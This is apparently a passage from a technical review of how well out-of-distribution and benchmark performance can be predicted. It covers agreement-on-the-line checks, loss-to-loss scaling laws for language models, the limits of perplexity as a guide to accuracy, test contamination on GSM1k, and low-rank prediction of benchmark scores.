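*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) criticises existing methods for relying only on evidence from the model being evaluated, whose predictions become biased under a shift. Its method adds guidance from a foundation model. This should help most when the foundation model has not learned the same spurious features, since otherwise the two models will share mistakes.

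### How far to trust a straight agreement line

Baek and colleagues present the check as ALine's main advantage over other methods, which give no warning that they will fail. If agreement doesn't closely follow a line, the user knows not to rely on the prediction. This warning was useful in tests by Saxena and colleagues, who reported shifts where agreement had an R² of 0.95 or less separately from their main comparison. On those 12 shifts, ALine-D's errors ranged from 10% to 74% of the true accuracy, and ATC did better on 11.

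R² is a poor guide to the size of the error, however. Camelyon17 had the lowest R² of the 12, at 0.59, but also the smallest error, at 10%. CIFAR-100 images with a simulated frosted-glass effect had an R² of 0.93 and an error of 66%. Part of that difference arises because errors are measured relative to the true accuracy, so missing by the same number of percentage points gives a larger error when accuracy is low.

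Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because agreement can follow a straight line that differs from the accuracy line. On CIFAR-10.2, agreement had an R² of 0.996, but for a model with 95% ID accuracy, the agreement line predicts 87.6% OOD accuracy and the accuracy line predicts 83.6%. A developer who mistook the first figure for the second would credit the model with 4 points of effective robustness that it doesn't have. The fine-tuned models that differed only in the order of their training data would also have passed a test of straightness, even though the errors in their predicted accuracy were much larger.

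A user can reduce some of these risks by varying the last layer's starting weights and by looking for features that all the models might share. Saxena and colleagues advise against using agreement as the only evidence of OOD performance. The most direct additional evidence comes from labelling a small random sample of the new examples. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) notes that the number of labels needed depends on the precision and confidence the user wants, not on the distribution the examples come from.

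Estimating a model's accuracy p from a random sample of n labelled examples gives an average error of about 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Matching ALine-D's error of 1.30 points on the satellite images would take about 940 labels if the true accuracy were 53%, so using agreement saves a lot of labelling there. Matching its error of 5.47 points on the tissue slides would take about 45 labels if the true accuracy were 70%.

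## Scaling studies and meta-analyses of language models

An image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 has an obvious ID test set because all its training data come from one known source. But a large language model learns from a collection of web pages, books and code that its developer often keeps secret, so outsiders can't tell which tests resemble its training data. Researchers therefore usually measure ID performance as the model's loss on held-out text of the kind used in pretraining, and OOD performance as its loss or accuracy on other text or on particular tasks.

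A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and one of 10% gives 2.30, so a lower loss is better. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Because text is partly unpredictable, even a perfect model would have some loss, called the irreducible loss.

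### Predicting one loss from another

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 language models, 88 on each of six text collections. The models had between 20 million and 1.7 billion parameters, or weights. One collection was entirely code, while others contained little or none. The losses followed a shifted power law:

second loss = K × (first loss − E₀)^κ + E₁

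E₀ and E₁ are the irreducible losses on the two axes, which the researchers estimated separately, and K and κ are fitted parameters. After the irreducible losses are subtracted, taking logarithms straightens the relation, as the probit does for accuracy, and the resulting line has slope κ. If κ is 1, the relation is straight even without the logarithm.

The formula applies to three comparisons. In the table, "matching" models have the same number of parameters and were trained on the same number of tokens.

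| Comparison | First loss | Second loss |
|---|---|---|
| Train to train | Model trained on collection A, tested on A | Matching model trained on B, tested on B |
| Train to test | Model trained on A, tested on A | Same model, tested on other text or a task |
| Test to test | Model trained on A, tested on a task | Matching model trained on B, tested on the same task |

The train-to-test comparison is the closest counterpart of accuracy on the line because it is the only one that relates two scores of the same model. The other two help a developer estimate the effect of changing the training data.

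The train-to-train curves were nearly straight, with κ between 0.88 and 1.13. For FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and StarCoder, a collection of code, the fitted values are K = 0.63, κ = 1.10, E₀ = 1.97 and E₁ = 0.85. A loss of 3.00 on the web pages corresponds to a loss of 0.63 × (3.00 − 1.97)^1.10 + 0.85, or 1.50, for the matching model trained and tested on code.

The train-to-test curves bent more. For multiple-choice tasks, Brandfonbrener and colleagues measured the loss on the text of the correct answer. The table shows values calculated from their fits for models trained on FineWeb-Edu and tested on HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) and ARC-Easy (school science questions).

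| Training loss | HellaSwag loss | ARC-Easy loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.08 | 4.80 |
| 2.75 | 2.83 | 4.35 |
| 2.50 | 2.59 | 3.79 |
| 2.25 | 2.36 | 3.03 |

Each step lowers the HellaSwag loss by about the same amount, but the gains on ARC-Easy grow from 0.45 to 0.76. Further progress on English text, by contrast, brings less and less progress on code. The fits also imply that a model trained on one collection would never get close to the irreducible loss on another, however large the model became.

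To test extrapolation, the researchers trained six models of 3.3 billion parameters with about 20 times the computation of the largest models in the fits. In the most practical test, a developer has trained a large model on FineWeb-Edu but only eight small models on a new collection, and wants to predict how well a large model trained on the new collection would do on a task. The table gives the average prediction error as a percentage of the actual loss.

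| Task | Predicted from training loss | Predicted from task loss | Predicted from amount of computation | Assuming no change from the first large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 1.6% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 9.2% |
| ARC-Easy | 10.2% | 17.6% | 14.3% | 24.8% |
| MMLU, humanities | 2.8% | 23.1% | 4.4% | 11.0% |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 6.4% | 6.4% | 5.9% | 11.5% |

Brandfonbrener and colleagues write that their predictions extrapolate well, which is true for HellaSwag but overstated for ARC-Easy. On the humanities questions of MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, predicting from the task loss was worse than assuming the new data made no difference. Task losses are noisy, and this method has them on both axes.

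Predicting training loss was more reliable. A scaling curve from an old collection, adapted using eight small models trained on the new one, had an average R² of at least 0.986 across all 88 models trained on the new collection. A curve fitted to the eight models alone had an R² between 0.450 and 0.975.

### What moves the curve

All of these models had the same basic design. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) varied the design and the data to see which changed the train-to-test curve. The study used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, so it covered far fewer separately trained models.

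| What the researchers changed | Options | Effect on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | FineWeb-Edu, C4, several versions of The Pile | Large |
| Tokenizer, which splits text into tokens | Vocabularies of about 50,000 or 128,000 tokens | Minor |
| Architecture | Llama and GPT (transformers), Mamba (a state-space model) | Slight |
| Model size | Different depths and widths | Negligible |
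| Context length | 1,024, 2,048 or 3,076 tokens | Negligible |
| Optimization | Learning rate, its schedule and weight decay | Negligible |

Pretraining data affected loss more than architecture did in a comparison of Llama and Mamba models with about 420 million parameters, each trained on roughly 8 billion tokens. After training on FineWeb-Edu, the average task loss was 3.88 for Mamba and 4.04 for Llama. After training on C4, a general web collection, it was 4.75 for Mamba and 4.78 for Llama. Changing the architecture moved the average by at most 0.16, while changing the data moved it by at least 0.74. On MMLU, Mamba's loss was 2.14 with FineWeb-Edu and 5.04 with C4. But C4 gave a slightly lower loss on HellaSwag, so the best data depend on the task. Pretraining data had also mattered most for CLIP's robustness to new images.

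Some published models trained on FineWeb-Edu were off the curve, possibly because they use the same table of numbers to encode tokens and to predict them (weight tying), though the researchers did not test this explanation. The power law also fitted less well at high losses, early in training. Even removing duplicates from The Pile shifted the curve slightly. The researchers used only standard training methods, and they cite another team's finding that gradually adding layers to a model during training changes how perplexity translates into accuracy.

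### Why accuracy is harder to predict than loss

A predictable loss does not guarantee predictable accuracy. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mamba never did better than chance on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, but its loss on the correct answers followed the power law as closely as it did on other tasks.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how often task performance itself is predictable. They took 46 tasks from a 2024 scaling study by Gadre and colleagues and looked for a relation of this form, where x is the loss on held-out text:

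performance = a × exp(c × x) + b

The expected relationship between loss and task performance is a straight line once the loss has been transformed. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) followed it closely. On the other 28, performance got worse as the loss improved, changed direction, was very noisy, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose suddenly. Gadre and colleagues had reported good predictions for an average over selected tasks, which is compatible with irregular results on single tasks.

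Accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers, which explains part of the conflict with the loss studies. The table follows a made-up model on one multiple-choice question, which it answers by picking the most probable option.

| Stage of training | Probability of correct answer | Probability of best wrong answer | Loss | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 5% | 40% | 3.00 | No |
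| Middle | 20% | 30% | 1.61 | No |
| Late | 35% | 30% | 1.05 | Yes |

The loss improves throughout, but accuracy changes only at the last stage. If many questions reach that stage at about the same time, accuracy jumps. Accuracy can fall while the loss improves if a wrong answer gains probability faster than the correct one.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues had the same difficulty when they fitted their power law to error rates. The law fit the average error rate over seven tasks fairly well but was systematically wrong for some individual tasks, because a power law has no upper limit while a weak model's error rate levels off at chance. They also found that the loss on correct answers had roughly the same relation to the error rate whatever the pretraining data, so the data seem to affect accuracy mostly through this loss.

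Lourie and colleagues measured task performance, not the loss on correct answers, so we don't know whether that loss would have been regular on the 28 irregular tasks. They also found problems that the distinction between loss and accuracy doesn't explain. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions, models pretrained on the RedPajama collection seemed to improve sooner than models pretrained on C4 when the researchers measured loss on C4 text, but later when they measured loss on code. Shi and colleagues found the same problem with CLIP, where the choice of ID test set determined which models looked more robust.

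Whether a task showed a clean trend also depended on the models and test settings. Performance on CommonsenseQA changed direction in the data from Gadre and colleagues but followed a clean trend in a second study, which used different models and a different number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second study because the models' losses covered too narrow a range. The 39% therefore applies to one set of models and test settings and is not a general success rate. Still, a developer who needs accuracy on a particular task can't assume it will follow a line.

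Two models with the same training loss can differ in accuracy. In *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that on C-Eval, an exam benchmark, smaller models could outperform larger ones with the same training loss. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, models trained with a constant learning rate did better than models with the same loss whose learning rate gradually fell. Model size and learning-rate schedule had hardly affected the curves in *LLMs on the Line*, but those curves related losses to other losses rather than to accuracy.

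Xu and colleagues also explain why a model's average loss on a benchmark is a poor guide to its accuracy. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 on one question and 3.0 on another. It gives the correct answers probabilities of about 90% and 5%, so if it samples its answers, its expected accuracy is about 48%. A model with a loss of 1.55 on both questions has the same average loss but an expected accuracy of about 21%.

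They solve this by grouping questions of similar difficulty. They sample 100 answers to each question from each of several small models, then group questions whose success rates rise similarly with model size. They fit a curve to each group, extrapolate only the groups that improve steadily, and use those to estimate the score on the whole benchmark. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the average error over eight benchmarks was 1.55 points. The method predicts accuracy from computation rather than ID performance, but it suggests that some irregular curves come from mixing easy and hard questions.

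### Confident mistakes on unfamiliar data

Two studies from 2026 tested how reliable loss is when the data change. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small models, with 4 to 75 million parameters excluding those that represent tokens. They tested whether the effective rank of a finished model predicts its performance. Effective rank is a geometric property that measures how evenly the matrix that produces the model's predictions uses its available directions.

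Loss on code from 100 programming languages was nearly a linear function of in-distribution (ID) loss but had no consistent relation to effective rank. Models with about the same ID loss could have very different effective ranks. ID loss was therefore the better predictor. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on Python code, however, pretraining loss no longer reliably predicted the new loss. These models are tiny by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about large ones.

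In the other study, lower loss did not go with higher accuracy on new data. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, trained a small transformer to determine whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. The training strings had up to 16 digits, and the OOD test strings had 128. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 100 steps over 5,000 steps of training. On familiar lengths, the correlation between log perplexity and accuracy was −0.94, so lower perplexity went with higher accuracy. On the long strings, the correlation was positive, and the checkpoint with the best OOD accuracy had one of the worst OOD perplexities.

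Overconfidence explains how this can happen. If a model answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy a and always gives its chosen answer a probability q, its loss is:

−a × ln(q) − (1 − a) × ln(1 − q)

A model with 60% accuracy and 60% confidence has a loss of 0.67, while one with 80% accuracy and 99% confidence has a loss of 0.93, because each mistake has a loss of 4.6. Choosing by perplexity would therefore select the less accurate model. On familiar data, confidence usually rises with accuracy, so perplexity and accuracy rank models the same way.

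Veličković and colleagues also prove that average loss can hide mistakes. For a broad class of transformers, a model that confidently copies one sufficiently long string of digits must fail to copy some other string, yet its average loss on the two strings is close, because a single wrong digit hardly affects an average over thousands. The experiment shows that perplexity can rank checkpoints wrongly, but it doesn't show how often this happens, since it used one small model on an artificial task.

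### Success on several OOD tests

Even a direct measurement of OOD accuracy covers only one kind of new data. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* examined whether a language model that does unusually well on one OOD test also does unusually well on others. Checkpoints with higher ID accuracy tend to do better on every test, so the researchers used partial correlations, which remove the effect of ID accuracy. In the made-up example below, each difference is a checkpoint's score minus the score predicted from its ID accuracy.

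| ID accuracy | Test A | Predicted A | Difference | Test B | Predicted B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 50% | +2 | 51% | 52% | −1 |
| 70% | 53% | 55% | −2 | 59% | 58% | +1 |
| 80% | 58% | 60% | −2 | 65% | 64% | +1 |
| 90% | 67% | 65% | +2 | 69% | 70% | −1 |

Scores on tests A and B have a correlation of 0.88, which suggests that the tests measure much the same thing. But the differences between actual and predicted scores have a correlation of −1 (the partial correlation), so a checkpoint that scores higher than predicted on A always scores lower than predicted on B. Each difference is a form of effective robustness, measured against a baseline fitted to checkpoints of the same model.

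The researchers fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2 models with up to 32 billion parameters to decide how two sentences are logically related, such as whether the first implies the second. They trained the models on 32 to 128 examples from either SNLI or MNLI and used seven other datasets as OOD tests.

The partial correlation between two tests could be positive for one model and negative for another, and larger models did not show stronger correlations. The largest OPT model, fine-tuned on SNLI, scored 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing scores 50%. Good results on one OOD test are therefore poor evidence of general robustness.

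Some of the inconsistency may be noise, because OPT models scored close to 50% on several tests, where differences between checkpoints are largely due to chance. The study also covered only one task, and the researchers could not rule out that the models had seen some of the test data in pretraining.

### New questions and leaked questions

Leaked test questions are a greater concern for language models than they were for the image classifiers tested on remade photograph sets. A model trained on a benchmark's questions and answers can score well from memory. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tested for this by commissioning GSM1k, a remake of GSM8K with 1,205 new problems that people wrote without help from a language model.

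The researchers matched GSM1k to GSM8K in the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. When annotators saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Other annotators solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, so the new problems were probably no harder.

Some models nevertheless did up to 8 points worse on GSM1k, including most models in the Phi and Mistral families. The strongest models of mid-2024 lost little or nothing, and some Claude models did better on the new problems. If GSM1k were simply harder, all models should have lost accuracy. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of GSM8K problems tended to lose more, which suggests memorization, but that probability accounted for only about a third of the variation in rank (r² = 0.36). Memorization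 and real ability can also coexist, as in Phi-2, which lost 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems.

A leaked question and a distribution shift can both make a new score lower than an old one. A leak inflates the old score, so the model falls below the line that other models follow, and the new score is the better estimate of its ability. With a shift, both scores can be accurate, but for different data. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that the gap between GSM8K and GSM1k could come from memorization, imperfect matching of the two problem sets, or training that suits GSM8K's style too closely, and that test scores alone cannot distinguish these causes. It proposes also examining the models' internal representations and checking whether superficial features can tell the two sets apart, which they should not if the matching worked.

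A model may also have trained on questions similar to those in the test, which falls between a leak and a shift. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls this task contamination and compares a model that has seen three problems in the style of GSM8K with one that has seen 10,000. Neither has seen the test questions, but the test is much more familiar to the second model. The same benchmark can therefore be close to ID for one model and OOD for another.

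Such differences in familiarity can change rankings. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), models ranked differently on GSM8K than on MathQA, another set of mathematics problems. The two rankings became much more similar once the researchers adapted every model to each task before testing it.

### Predicting one benchmark from others

Developers of current models report scores on dozens of benchmarks, so researchers can test how well scores on some predict scores on the rest. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two earlier studies that found moderate to strong correlations between benchmarks, averaging 0.56 in one and 0.73 in the other. Some pairs can correlate weakly even when the average is high. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.82, but only 0.04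 between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 leading models on 133 benchmarks as of May 2026. Only 23.3% of the possible scores were available. They found that two numbers per model were enough to account for most of the differences in scores. On the logit scale, their method predicts a model's score on a benchmark by multiplying each of the model's two numbers by a weight for that benchmark and adding the results. If one number were enough, the models' scores on any two benchmarks would fall on a line when plotted against each other. With two numbers, predicting a model's score on one benchmark generally takes its scores on two others, much as Shi and colleagues needed two ID accuracies to predict the OOD accuracy of image models.

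When the researchers hid some of the known scores, their method recovered them with a median error of 4.6 points. Scores on five well-chosen benchmarks predicted the rest with a median error of 3.93 points. In a stricter test, they predicted the scores of 27 newly released models using five known scores per model and otherwise only data from before each release, with a median error of 4.83 points. These predictions are accurate enough to decide which benchmarks are worth running, but not to choose between two models that differ by a point or two.

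Some of the error comes from the scores themselves, which can differ by more than 5 points depending on the testing software. The public scores also come from benchmarks that developers know and may try to improve on. Zeng and Papailiopoulos caution that a predictable benchmark can still be worth running, because the results may reveal leaked questions or failures on new kinds of data.
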